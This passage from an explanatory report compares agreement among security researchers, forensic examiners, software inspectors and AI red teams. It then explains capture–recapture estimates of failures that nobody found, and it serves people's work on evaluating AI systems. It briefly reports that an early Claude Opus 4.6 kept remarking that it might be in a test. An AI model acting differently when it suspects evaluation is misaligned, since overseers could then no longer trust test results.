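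The chance that someone else finds the same vulnerability also depends on how many people are looking. Suppose 100 other researchers search a product independently, and each has the same chance of finding a certain vulnerability. If the chance that at least one of them finds it is 12.7 per cent, each researcher's chance is about 0.14 per cent. Nobody knows how many people searched Chrome or Android, for how long, or in which parts of the code. Disclosure records also leave out people who searched and found nothing.

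A fixed test avoids these difficulties because two teams get the same target and the same amount of time, and researchers compare everything the teams report. The lower figure in security (12.7 per cent, against 27 per cent in usability) therefore doesn't show that security testers are less consistent. The rate among all of a product's researchers could be 12.7 per cent even if any two of them would agree on half their findings after a week with the same small piece of code.

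### The same tools and the same code

AI tools seem to have made duplicate reports much more common. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a software developer, as saying that the Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, but between five and ten a day by the spring of 2026. Tarreau said that most reports were now correct, and that duplicates arrived every day from people using the same or slightly different tools, which had never happened before.

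Duplicates would have become far more common even without better or more similar tools, because the number of reports rose about twentyfold, and twenty times as many reports form about 400 times as many pairs that could match. But Linux creator Linus Torvalds also blames the tools. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes him as complaining of "different people finding the same things with the same tools".

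When two such reports match, they may still be more likely to be valid than a single report. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that people report perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, more than once. He thinks the invalid reports so far have each been wrong in a different way. That is only a maintainer's impression, however, and Hossain and colleagues found that AI judges from different companies often make the same mistakes.

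*HoF-Bench* (2026) provides better evidence on how several AI reviewers perform on the same code. It tests whether AI models can find real, publicly registered vulnerabilities that other AI systems had already discovered. Ten models, five open-weight and five inexpensive commercial, received the files that contained the flaws. A report counted only if it described the known vulnerability, not just the right file or type of flaw. An automated judge decided this without knowing which model had written the report.

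Across all runs, the models in *HoF-Bench* rediscovered most of the vulnerabilities, but no single run did. Repeated scans gave the most consistent improvement. Dividing the same number of scans among different models helped further, because the models missed somewhat different flaws. Similarly, when Galea Curmi and Wilde scanned one codebase, even the best configuration missed many flaws that others found. *HoF-Bench* makes the search easier by giving models the relevant files instead of a whole project.

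Human reviewers might agree more, at least on ordinary bugs. Lauesen and Musgrove give a rule of thumb that good reviewers find around 90 per cent of the bugs in a program and report few false ones. Two such reviewers would both find at least 80 per cent of the bugs. But a rule of thumb about ordinary bugs is weak evidence about security flaws, many of which remain for years in code that experts have read. The vulnerabilities in Ablon and Bogart's collection became public an average of 6.9 years after their initial discovery.

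### Which lessons apply to AI systems?

Usability testers already deal with something like a model's random outputs. A page that confuses one user in ten resembles a prompt that makes a model fail once in ten attempts, so the calculation for five users also applies to five attempts. Running more attempts reduces the disagreement between red teams that this randomness causes, and it is much cheaper than recruiting more users.

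Red teams have to come up with their own conversations, so the 17 per cent median from studies in which evaluators did not watch the same users is probably a closer guide to open-ended red teaming than the 42 per cent for shared recordings. Teams with the same instructions and tools might find more of the same flaws, as the growing number of duplicate findings in security suggests.

Matching reports is also easier in security. If two people trace their reports to the same faulty line of code, and one repair fixes both, they have almost certainly found the same vulnerability. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters, and developers usually can't trace a failure to a few of them. Retraining the model to refuse Team A's request may also stop Team B's attack, but this may only be because the model has become more cautious in general. A shared repair is therefore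 much less reliable evidence of a shared flaw in AI systems than in code.

The product's stage of development may matter just as much. Lauesen and Musgrove suggest that few problems were on most of the hotel teams' lists because developers had probably fixed the obvious ones before the website opened. Red teams may likewise agree on the many obvious failures of an early chatbot, then agree much less on the finished product, even if their skill and methods stay the same.

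## How consistent are forensic examiners who see the same evidence?

Forensic researchers can give many examiners the same evidence, and because the researchers know its true origin, they can check whether examiners who agree are also right. Fingerprint examiners who compare the same two prints usually reach the same answer, and different examiners almost never make the same false match. They agree less about which details a print contains, and finding those details is closer to what red teams do. One firearms study's error rate is about 1 per cent or about 51 per cent, depending on how "inconclusive" answers are counted.

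### Tests with known answers

In 2004, the FBI misidentified a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. A review committee at its laboratory then recommended testing how well examiners perform, which led to the first large black-box study of fingerprint examination. In a black-box study, researchers assemble pairs of samples, some from the same source and some from different sources, and ask examiners which are which. According to the US National Institute of Justice, such a study treats examiners' education, experience, equipment and procedure as a single box with inputs and outputs, ignoring how they reach their conclusions.

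The researchers measure accuracy by comparing examiners' answers with the known correct answers, which serve the same purpose as flaws planted in AI models. They measure repeatability by giving an examiner the same pair again, and reproducibility by giving that pair to other examiners.

### Same prints, same verdict?

In Ulery and colleagues' *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of fingerprints from a pool of 744 pairs. Each pair had a latent print, the kind people leave at crime scenes, and a print taken under controlled conditions. To make the pairs from different fingers hard to tell apart, the researchers searched a database of 58 million people for similar prints. Examiners first decided whether the latent print was usable, then chose between identification, exclusion and inconclusive.

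The examiners made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or 0.1 per cent. They also wrongly excluded 7.5 per cent of the pairs from the same finger. Most examiners made at least one wrong exclusion, yet 65 per cent said they were not aware of having made any since their training.

No two examiners made the same false match, so a second, independent examination would have exposed all six false matches. Examiners did sometimes wrongly exclude the same pair, and Ulery and colleagues estimate that two examiners would both wrongly exclude a same-finger pair 0.85 per cent of the time.

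An average of 23 examiners judged each pair, and they were unanimous on 48 per cent of the same-finger pairs and 33 per cent of the different-finger pairs. Unanimity is a strict test with so many examiners. If each independently had a 97 per cent chance of giving the usual answer, all 23 would give it only about half the time.

Ulery and colleagues retested 72 of these examiners and compared how often examiners repeated their own decisions with how often other examiners reproduced them.

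| Decision and difficulty, as the first examiner rated it | Same examiner repeated it | Another examiner reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification, obvious to medium | 92% | 85% |
| Identification, difficult or very difficult | 69% | 55% |
| Exclusion, obvious to medium | 88% | 77% |
| Exclusion, difficult or very difficult | 70% | 50% |

Examiners rarely switched between identification and exclusion. Most changes were to or from a verdict that the prints did not contain enough information. On pairs from different fingers, examiners disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70 per cent as often as they disagreed with each other. Much of the disagreement between examiners came from borderline prints on which individuals were also inconsistent, so measuring only that disagreement could lead someone to overestimate the effect of differences in skill or training.

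The retest also included 226 wrong exclusions. The original examiners repeated 30 per cent of them, and other examiners would have made an estimated 19 per cent of the same errors. A second person is the better check partly because a few error-prone examiners make a disproportionate share of the mistakes, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to be more accurate. Still, the difference is smaller than one might expect. These 72 examiners had wrongly excluded 8.8 per cent of same-finger pairs. Ulery and colleagues estimate that rechecking every exclusion would reduce this to 2.7 per cent if examiners checked their own work, and to 1.7 per cent if someone else did so without knowing the first answer.

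*Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) describes a newer black-box study, which Hicklin and three co-authors ran in 2022 and published in 2025. The study assigned each of 156 examiners 20 pairs of prints from the same finger and 80 from different fingers, and collected 14,224 responses. False matches made up 0.2 per cent of responses to different-finger pairs, and wrong exclusions 4.2 per cent of responses to same-finger pairs. Leaving out responses in which examiners called the print unusable raises the second figure to about 5 per cent, closer to the 7.5 per cent from 2011.

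Again, no two examiners made the same false match, while examiners reproduced 15 per cent of wrong exclusions. But one participant made most of the false matches. A study of red teams would probably have far fewer than 156 teams, so one unusual team could affect its results even more.

### Which details do examiners mark?

Examiners have to search for the details they mark within a print, whereas in comparison studies the researchers choose which two prints to compare. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2016), in *Interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints*, asked 170 examiners to mark all the minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, on 22 crime-scene prints each. About 12 examiners marked each print.

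The researchers then had to decide which marks referred to the same point. A program grouped marks that lay within 0.38 mm of each other, slightly less than the usual distance between ridges. It sometimes merged neighbouring points into one group, so the researchers split groups that had grown too large. Small changes to this cutoff greatly changed the number of groups, especially groups with only one mark, so matching is difficult even when every finding is a position on a picture.

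When one examiner marked a point, another had, on average, a 63 per cent chance of marking it too. This measure is close to positive specific agreement and corresponds to an any-two agreement of roughly 46 per cent, slightly above the 30 to 42 per cent for usability evaluators who watched the same recordings.

Agreement looks lower if each distinct point counts once. The examiners made 44,941 marks at 10,324 distinct points, and 4,269 of those points were each marked by only one examiner. These lone marks are 9 per cent of all marks but cover 41 per cent of all points. Most examiners marked the obvious points, and many added a few that nobody else marked. A set of red-team reports could follow the same pattern, with most entries confirmed by another team but a large share of the distinct failures found by only one.

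Examiners agreed more often where the print was clear. The chance that a second examiner would mark the same point as the first was 70 per cent where the first had called the print clear and 47 per cent where the first had called it unclear. In areas that most examiners considered unclear, 36 per cent of marks were at least 2.5 mm, or about five ridges, from the nearest point that a majority had marked. Some examiners may have been marking what others took to be a different, overlapping print.

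Examiners agreed even less on the differences they marked to justify an exclusion, not much more than chance would produce. This result may overstate their disagreement, because a difference in the general flow of the ridges has no single position to mark. But examiners can clearly reach the same verdict from different details, much as METR and Anthropic both called a risk low for different reasons.

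Nobody knows the correct set of minutiae for a smudged print, so Ulery and colleagues could measure agreement but not accuracy. They cite the fingerprint researcher Glenn Langenburg, who observed that Dutch examiners marked fewer and more reproducible minutiae than American ones. Langenburg attributed this to training and procedures that reward marking what other examiners will also mark. Rewarding agreement makes sense for evidence in court, but it could harm red teaming. A team credited only for findings that another team reproduced would have a reason to leave out its most unusual ones.

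### Is "inconclusive" an error?

Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, tested 173 examiners on 8,640 comparisons, half of them between cartridge cases. After unsuitable samples and unclear records were removed, 2,835 answers remained for cartridge cases from different guns. Of these, 26 were identifications (same gun), 1,434 were inconclusive and 1,375 were eliminations (different guns). For cartridge cases from the same gun, 1,056 answers were identifications, 339 were inconclusive and 25 were eliminations.

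These counts can produce very different error rates:

| How "inconclusive" counts | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| As a valid answer, never an error | 26 of 2,835 (0.9%) | 25 of 1,420 (1.8%) |
| Not at all | 26 of 1,401 (1.9%) | 25 of 1,081 (2.3%) |
| Always as an error | 1,460 of 2,835 (51%) | 364 of 1,420 (26%) |

Khan and Carriquiry (2022) report in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* that researchers almost always count inconclusive answers as correct. An examiner can therefore lower the measured error rate by avoiding hard comparisons. In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) recommend calculating error rates twice, counting every inconclusive answer first as an identification and then as an elimination. If examiners had been forced to choose, their error rate would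 have fallen between the two results.

Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) argue against reducing the results to two error rates in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*. They imagine one method that always gives an inconclusive answer and another that always gives the right one. If inconclusive answers never count as errors, both methods have error rates of zero, but the first is useless. They recommend publishing how often each answer occurred for samples from the same source and for samples from different sources. Readers can then calculate any rate they want, as in the table above.

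Others have proposed letting a panel of experts, or the majority of participants, decide whether an inconclusive answer was justified. Swofford and colleagues reply that this confuses agreement with accuracy. An examiner who disagrees with the majority has not necessarily said anything false about the gun.

Examiners gave inconclusive answers for 51 per cent of the cartridge cases from different guns but only 24 per cent of those from the same gun. Guyll and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, found the same tendency among 228 examiners and argue that an inconclusive answer is evidence in a suspect's favour. They consider the technique valid and highly accurate when examiners reach a conclusion. Rosenblum, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Misuse of statistical method results in highly biased interpretation of forensic evidence*, dispute Guyll and colleagues'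 statistics.

An inconclusive answer sometimes reflects a laboratory's rules more than the evidence. About 7 per cent of the examiners in Monson and colleagues' study worked in laboratories that did not allow them to eliminate a gun based on its fine individual marks. Two examiners who saw the same marks and privately reached the same conclusion could therefore have given different answers. Swofford and colleagues distinguish between whether an examiner followed the method and how well the method works. It is easy to mistake a difference in laboratory rules for a difference in skill.

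### Who took part, and which guns?

Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 firearms studies and concluded that none could establish how accurate examiners are. They criticise the treatment of inconclusive answers and the choice of participants and guns. Volunteers may not be typical examiners, and they know they are taking a test. None of the studies reported using damaged or corroded guns, although guns in real cases may be both. Monson and colleagues, by contrast, chose guns and ammunition that would make comparisons difficult, and think their error rates may be an upper bound for ordinary casework.

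More than 30 per cent of the answers were missing from one large analysis by Monson's group, because examiners dropped out or skipped items. If examiners tend to skip the comparisons they find hardest, the remaining answers will make them look more accurate than they are. A red-teaming study would have the same problem if struggling teams withdrew.

Examiners' results vary greatly even between guns of the same model. When they compared cartridge cases from different guns, they eliminated between 26 and 86 per cent of the pairs, depending on which of 27 Beretta pistols was involved. Thousands of comparisons that share a few dozen guns are therefore much weaker evidence than thousands of unrelated comparisons. Monson and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.5 to 1.6 per cent for false positives with cartridge cases, but Cuellar and colleagues calculate that an interval accounting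 for the study's use of only 37 guns would extend to at least 18 per cent. Their calculation uses the number of guns, the study design and the overall error rate, so it may allow for more variation between guns than there was.

Monson and colleagues' counts still show that examiners distinguished matching from non-matching cases much better than chance, even if nobody can say how often a typical examiner errs in a real case. It would therefore be too harsh to conclude that a study with some of these flaws is useful only for planning later ones, though *Towards cumulative forensic science*, a reply by Chin, Growns and colleagues, notes that readers could take the criticism that way.

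### One digital file and 53 examiners

Digital forensic examiners search computers, phones and files for traces of what people did with them. Their work is more like red teaming than fingerprint comparison is, because they decide what to look at and what to write down. In a 2021 experiment, Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror gave 53 examiners the same file but different background information about the case. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that the examiners, who came from eight countries, were not very consistent with each other and that the background information affected what they observed.

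Sunde and Dror conclude that digital evidence is less objective than people often assume. The Justice Gap, a legal magazine, quotes them saying the work "involves many judgements and decisions that require interpretation and subjectivity". They see an urgent need for quality assurance to stop errors at this stage from affecting the rest of an investigation.

The effect on observation is especially worrying because if background information leads an examiner to overlook a trace, the report won't mention it and only a new search could find it. When two examiners interpret a recorded trace differently, a third can look at it and decide who is right. The experiment split 53 people into fairly small groups that received different background information, so it can't estimate the effect precisely. Those differences would also make examiners disagree, so the best evidence of inconsistency comes from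 comparing people who received the same information.

Credentials may not help much in choosing a reliable examiner. Forensic Resources' *Results from a Black Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* describes a separate study that collected information on examiners' laboratories, education and experience. Only completing a certification programme was associated with higher scores.

### What background information does to a verdict

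Knowing about a case can also change how examiners judge evidence they have already seen. In an early experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgements after being told that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The information may not have caused all of these changes. In Ulery and colleagues' retest, where nobody received such information, examiners changed about 10 per cent of their decisions on same-finger pairs and 14 per cent on different-finger pairs. The two experiments used different prints, so the difference between their figures does not measure the effect of context.

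The wider evidence is more convincing. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found signs of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. In one example, DNA analysts interpreted the same mixed sample differently if they knew a suspect had accepted a plea bargain.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes an analysis by William Thompson, who found that the risk of convicting an innocent person can increase greatly when irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker evidence as a match. Some people argue that context makes decisions more accurate, because a confession, for example, is evidence that the suspect was there. But using context this way also risks double counting. A jury that hears about a confession and a matching fingerprint will treat them as two pieces of evidence, although the examiner may have declared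 the match partly because of the confession.

### Hiding information and releasing it in order

Laboratories can withhold information that examiners do not need, such as a suspect's criminal record. Examiners do need some information that could bias them, so they can receive it later. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a procedure for this called Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the questioned document and forms an opinion of its letters before seeing the suspect's handwriting. The laboratory orders the remaining information by how relevant and objective it is and how likely it is to bias the expert.

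Examiners who verify a colleague's work may also need to be kept from knowing the colleague's conclusion. If they know they are given only identifications to verify, they can infer that conclusion without being told. Ulery and colleagues therefore recommend also giving them exclusions and inconclusive results to verify.

The evidence that these measures help is mostly indirect. Experiments show that irrelevant information can change verdicts, so withholding it would probably prevent some errors. The fingerprint studies suggest that an independent second examiner would catch every false match and an estimated 81 per cent of wrong exclusions. Ulery and colleagues calculated this from examiners' separate answers to the same pairs, not by comparing laboratories that used blind checks with laboratories that did not.

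Blinding can also make the test more realistic. Some laboratories mix samples with known answers into real casework, so examiners do not know which cases are tests. *Blind testing in firearms*, an account of one such programme, compares an inconclusive answer to the detection limit of a drug test, below which a laboratory cannot tell whether a drug is present. It also recommends investigating inconclusive answers when a clear answer was possible, because they may reveal a mistake in the examination.

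### What carries over to red teams

The high agreement between fingerprint examiners is a poor guide to how often two red teams will find the same failure. Examiners choose from a handful of answers about a pair of prints they are given, so they can't overlook the pair, and they would sometimes agree even if they guessed. A red team does something similar when it replays a failure another team reported. Searching for failures itself is more like marking minutiae, but the examiners all searched the same small image, while two red teams may never try the same kind of conversation.

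Tests with known answers are useful in both kinds of task, but they have to include cases with nothing to find. Fingerprint researchers could measure false matches only because they included prints from different fingers. Likewise, a study in which every AI model has a planted flaw can show how often teams miss flaws, but not how often they would report a flaw in a model that has none.

The retest of fingerprint examiners also suggests how to interpret disagreement between red teams. Suppose Teams A and B have 50 per cent any-two agreement. If each team's repeated searches agree with each other only 55 per cent of the time, most of the difference between A and B may be ordinary variation, and replacing one team with a supposedly better one might achieve little. If they agree 90 per cent of the time, the teams are probably searching in consistently different ways.

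Red teams also need a rule for inconclusive results. Apollo Research gave an inconclusive result when it declined to judge an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that kept mentioning that it might be in a test. Suppose Team B replays 20 of Team A's findings, confirms 9, rejects 3 and cannot decide about 8. The teams agree on 75 per cent of findings if the undecided ones are left out, 45 per cent if they count as disagreements, and 85 per cent if they count as agreements. Team B can avoid choosing between these percentages by publishing the numbers of confirmed, rejected and undecided findings. A rule written before the replay also prevents Team B from calling a finding undecided merely because the result is awkward.

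## What does the overlap between teams say about failures nobody found?

After their extra month, the furniture shop's Teams A and B had found 12 and 8 failures, with 4 on both lists. We can use this overlap to estimate how many failures neither team found. Team B found 4 of Team A's 12 failures, or a third. If it also found a third of all the failures in the assistant, its 8 findings imply a total of 24. The teams found 16 distinct failures between them, so 8 would remain undiscovered.

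Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see what share of it carries marks. If *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the lengths of two lists and *N*₁₂ is the number of shared entries, the estimated total is

*N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂

The method is attractive because it needs only the two lists. But the estimate depends heavily on *N*₁₂, which is usually the smallest of the three numbers and the one that takes the most judgement to count.

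### When the overlap is small

Luck can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose the assistant has 24 failures, all equally easy to find, and two teams find 12 and 8 of them. The teams will share exactly 4, which gives the correct estimate, only a third of the time. About one time in ten they will share 2 or fewer, and the estimate will be at least 48. They will share 6 or more equally often, and the estimate will then be at most 16.

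If the teams have no findings in common, the formula divides by zero. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes a correction by Chapman that avoids this and reduces the formula's bias in small samples. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. For the shop, this gives 13 × 9 / 5 − 1, or about 22.

| Failures on both lists | Distinct failures found | Simple estimate of the total | Chapman's estimate |
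|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | None | 116 |
| 2 | 18 | 48 | 38 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| 6 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If the shop counts its two partial matches as full ones, it gets the row with 6 shared failures, and the simple estimate of unseen failures falls from 8 to 2. Chapman's correction doesn't make a small overlap much more informative. By the usual 95 per cent standard, an overlap of 4 is compatible with any total from 16 (nothing left to find) to about 70.

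### Two contractors and one requirement

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) applied the formula to a real purchase. Two contractors were competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a mobile land platform. They worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. Each kept a hazard log. An independent safety auditor compared the logs halfway through this stage, and a different auditor compared them again at the end without seeing the earlier results.

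Some hazards were easy to match because the contractors had used nearly the same words, but others took judgement. Contractor 1 listed "exposure to excessive noise" and Contractor 2 "high audible noise level", which probably mean the same thing, although loud equipment could also reveal soldiers' position to an enemy. The hardest cases were single entries that corresponded to several on the other list. Contractor 2's "human error", for example, covered Contractor 1's separate entries for stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate manuals. Some hazards had no match at all, including ordinary ones such as excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation.

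| Comparison | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | Shared | Distinct | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 84 |
| Midpoint, without optional extras | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 68 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |

At face value, the number of hazards that neither contractor had found fell from about 20 to about 1. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the contractors' analyses had matured, which is plausible. But the midpoint comparison included optional extras that the ministry later abandoned, and leaving these out reduces the midpoint figure to about 12. The change of auditor may also have lowered the final figure. In *Applying safety process measures*, an earlier presentation of the same case, Caseley (2004) reports that the second auditor matched hazards more loosely. If 5 of that auditor's 35 matches were too generous, the final estimate would be 55 hazards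 in total, with about 4 unseen.

The contractors were also designing different equipment, so some hazards may have existed in only one design. At the end, Contractor 2 had six hazards that Contractor 1 did not. Five were potentially catastrophic, and four of those five could have come from features missing from Contractor 1's design. Of Contractor 1's five unmatched hazards, two may not have been hazards at all, two may have been implied by entries in the other log, and only one looked like a possible omission. A hazard that exists in only one design can't be on both lists, which lowers the overlap and raises the estimate. But Caseley concedes that the teams were not truly independent, because they used the same standard and similar techniques. That would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

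Differences in effort probably don't explain much, since the contractors spent 344 and 350 hours on three tasks related to finding hazards. They agreed less well about severity. Of the 35 shared hazards, 23 had the same rating in both logs, 7 were one level apart, 3 were two levels apart, and 2 were rated negligible by one contractor and catastrophic by the other. Some of these disagreements again came from differences between the designs, as one contractor planned to use more toxic materials.

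The comparison was useful even if the estimate was wrong, because the ministry used only the two lists to tell the winning contractor about hazards it might have missed.

### Easy failures can hide hard ones

Capture–recapture is seriously misleading when some failures are much easier to find than others. Suppose the shop's assistant has 100 failures, and two new, equally skilled teams search it independently.

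| | Easy failures | Hard failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the assistant | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Chance that a team finds each one | 0.8 | 0.05 | – |
| Expected number on each list | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Expected number on both lists | 12.8 | 0.2 | 13 |
| Expected number on neither list | 0.8 | 72.2 | 73 |

With 20 failures on each list and 13 shared, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31. The teams have found 27 distinct failures, so the shop would think about 4 were still undiscovered, when 73 actually were.

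Their any-two agreement of 48 per cent would be very high compared with most usability studies. If all 100 failures had instead been equally hard to find, and each team had a 20 per cent chance of finding each one, the teams would again have found 20 apiece but shared only 4. Their agreement would have been 11 per cent, and the estimate of the total would have been correct. High agreement can therefore come from teams finding the same easy failures.

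Caseley and colleagues give a similar warning. If one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 20 of those 30, the formula estimates a total of 30. The longer list may be complete, or the second team may have made a cursory search and found only the obvious ones.

One remedy is to sort failures by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each class. In the example, the expected counts give 16 × 16 / 12.8, or 20 easy failures, and 4 × 4 / 0.2, or 80 hard ones, and both are correct. In practice, the teams would share no hard failures about 82 per cent of the time, and the simple formula would then give no estimate for the hard failures, which matter most.

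The Linux kernel experiment in *Patch-to-PoC* shows that difficult failures can stay hidden in a real automated search. The agent's first two runs reproduced 56 and 52 of the 100 known flaws, with 45 in common, so the formula gives a total of 65. That was close to the limit of what the agent could reproduce, since it never got past 64. But someone who had only the two lists would have concluded that about two flaws were left, when there were actually 37.

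The formula seems to work better for Shebl's two hospital groups. Each group listed 50 failures, and 17 were on both lists, which gives an estimated total of 147. By that estimate, the groups together found 56 per cent of the failures. Their lists covered a similar share of reported incidents, 59 per cent, but there were so few incidents that the match may be luck.

### Estimates from several teams

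With three or more teams, analysts can also use the number of teams that found each failure. If many failures turned up once and few turned up twice, there are probably many that nobody found. Chao's lower bound, named after the statistician Anne Chao, turns this into a minimum. If *t* teams took part, *f*₁ failures were found by exactly one team and *f*₂ by exactly two, the number of unseen failures should be at least about

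((*t* − 1) / *t*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

The formula allows failures to differ in difficulty, but it assumes that the teams are equally capable and search independently. It gives only a minimum because there could always be more failures that are too hard for these teams to find.

Suppose four teams search the assistant with 20 easy and 80 hard failures. On average they find 35 distinct failures, about 14 of them once and 4 twice. The bound adds 18 unseen failures, for a total of 53. This is much better than the two-team estimate of 31, but only about half the true number. With ten teams, the bound reaches 100 on average. By then, the teams have found nearly every easy failure more than twice, and the failures found only once or twice are all equally hard. Real failures will rarely divide neatly into two classes.

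Matching errors have a large effect here too. With 14 failures found once and 4 found twice, the four-team bound is 18 unseen failures. If the analyst mistakes two differently worded reports of one failure for separate failures, the counts become 16 found once and 3 found twice, and the bound rises to 32.

Another method, the jackknife, uses how much the tally would shrink without each team to estimate how much it would grow with more teams. In its simplest form, it multiplies *f*₁ by (*t* − 1)/*t* and adds the result to the number of distinct failures. For the four teams, this gives about 45, which is also far too low.

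Good–Turing coverage estimates how much of what another team reports would already be known. It is one minus the share of entries, across all the lists, that appear on only one list. The four teams' lists have 80 entries in total, of which about 14 appear on only one list, so coverage is about 82 per cent. Strictly, this measures how much of one team's list the other three had found. A fifth team would find about 20 failures, of which 3 would be new.

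Coverage can be high while most failures remain unseen, because it gives more weight to failures that teams often find. These four teams have 82 per cent coverage but have found only 35 of the 100 failures. The shop could use the coverage figure to help decide whether to hire another team of the same kind. It cannot use the figure to predict what a team with different tools or expertise would find, or to conclude that the assistant is safe.

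### Tests on documents with known defects

Software inspection is a good place to test these estimators because several people independently check the same document or program for defects, and researchers can use material whose defects they already know. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used inspections by software professionals at NASA. Six to eight people inspected each of eight requirements documents, which had 15 to 29 known defects each. The researchers formed teams of different sizes from these inspectors and compared each estimate with the true number of defects.

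The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator met Briand and colleagues' standard of a typical error of no more than 20 per cent and no extreme mistakes. With three inspectors, the jackknife's median estimate was 27 per cent too low. Chao's estimators were closer on average but occasionally far off, and one estimate from a team of three was fifteen times the true number. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife for teams of four or more. Their "true" numbers include only defects that somebody had already found, so even those may be too low.

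El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two inspectors in 48 situations, each with 30 defects and 1,000 inspections. When all the defects were easy to find and both inspectors were good, the median estimate from Chapman's formula was exactly right. When two thirds of the defects were hard to find, with the same inspectors, it was 53 per cent too low. In the least favourable situations, the inspectors usually found no defects in common, so the simple formula gave no answer in more than 900 of the 1,000 inspections. Chapman's formula always gave an answer, but it could be about 90 per cent too low.

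They nevertheless think that a poor estimate can support a good decision. Suppose a company reinspects a document if its inspectors seem to have found less than 57 per cent of the defects. They found 20 of 30, or 67 per cent, but the formula gives a total of 24, which implies that they found 83 per cent. Both figures are above 57 per cent, so the company correctly decides not to reinspect. In the simulations, using Chapman's estimator to decide worked better overall than never reinspecting. A red team's client could use an estimate in the same way, but wrongly stopping may do much more harm with a dangerous AI system than with a requirements document.

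A single team can also produce an estimate if the organisers plant some defects. If the team finds 8 of 10 planted defects, the organisers assume it found 80 per cent of the real ones. Mills proposed this for software in 1972, but Briand and colleagues cite a later objection that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. In that case, the team would have found less than 80 per cent of the real defects.

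All these methods also assume that the target does not change. Inspectors read identical documents, but a developer may update a chatbot before Team B starts. Team B can't find a failure that has already been repaired, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. The estimate also rises if the teams specialise, such as when one tests only for leaked information and the other only for bad advice. If the teams share tips, the overlap grows and the estimate falls.

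### Why separate teams miss the same things

Keeping teams apart does not make their mistakes independent. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program, and engineers run all the versions together and accept the majority's answer. This works well only if the versions tend to fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each student worked alone from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After every program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

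Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99 per cent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Given the individual failure rates, we would expect fewer than 130 such inputs if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Many of the joint failures involved programs from both universities, so they were not confined to programs by students who shared teachers.

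About half of the 45 faults found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. The specification did not cause these mistakes. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

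Knight and Leveson caution that their experiment used one fairly small program, so the result may not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program, which makes the question practical again. AI models tend to make the same errors, which is a reason for caution here too.

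Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically why programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is probably a hard one, and another program is more likely to fail on it too. They compare this to tossing two coins that each have a 40 per cent chance of tails under one condition and a 60 per cent chance under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time, rather than the 25 per cent expected if the tosses were independent.

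The same reasoning applies to red teams if a missed failure takes the place of a program's error. For a failure chosen at random,

chance that both teams miss it = (average chance of a miss)² + variance of that chance

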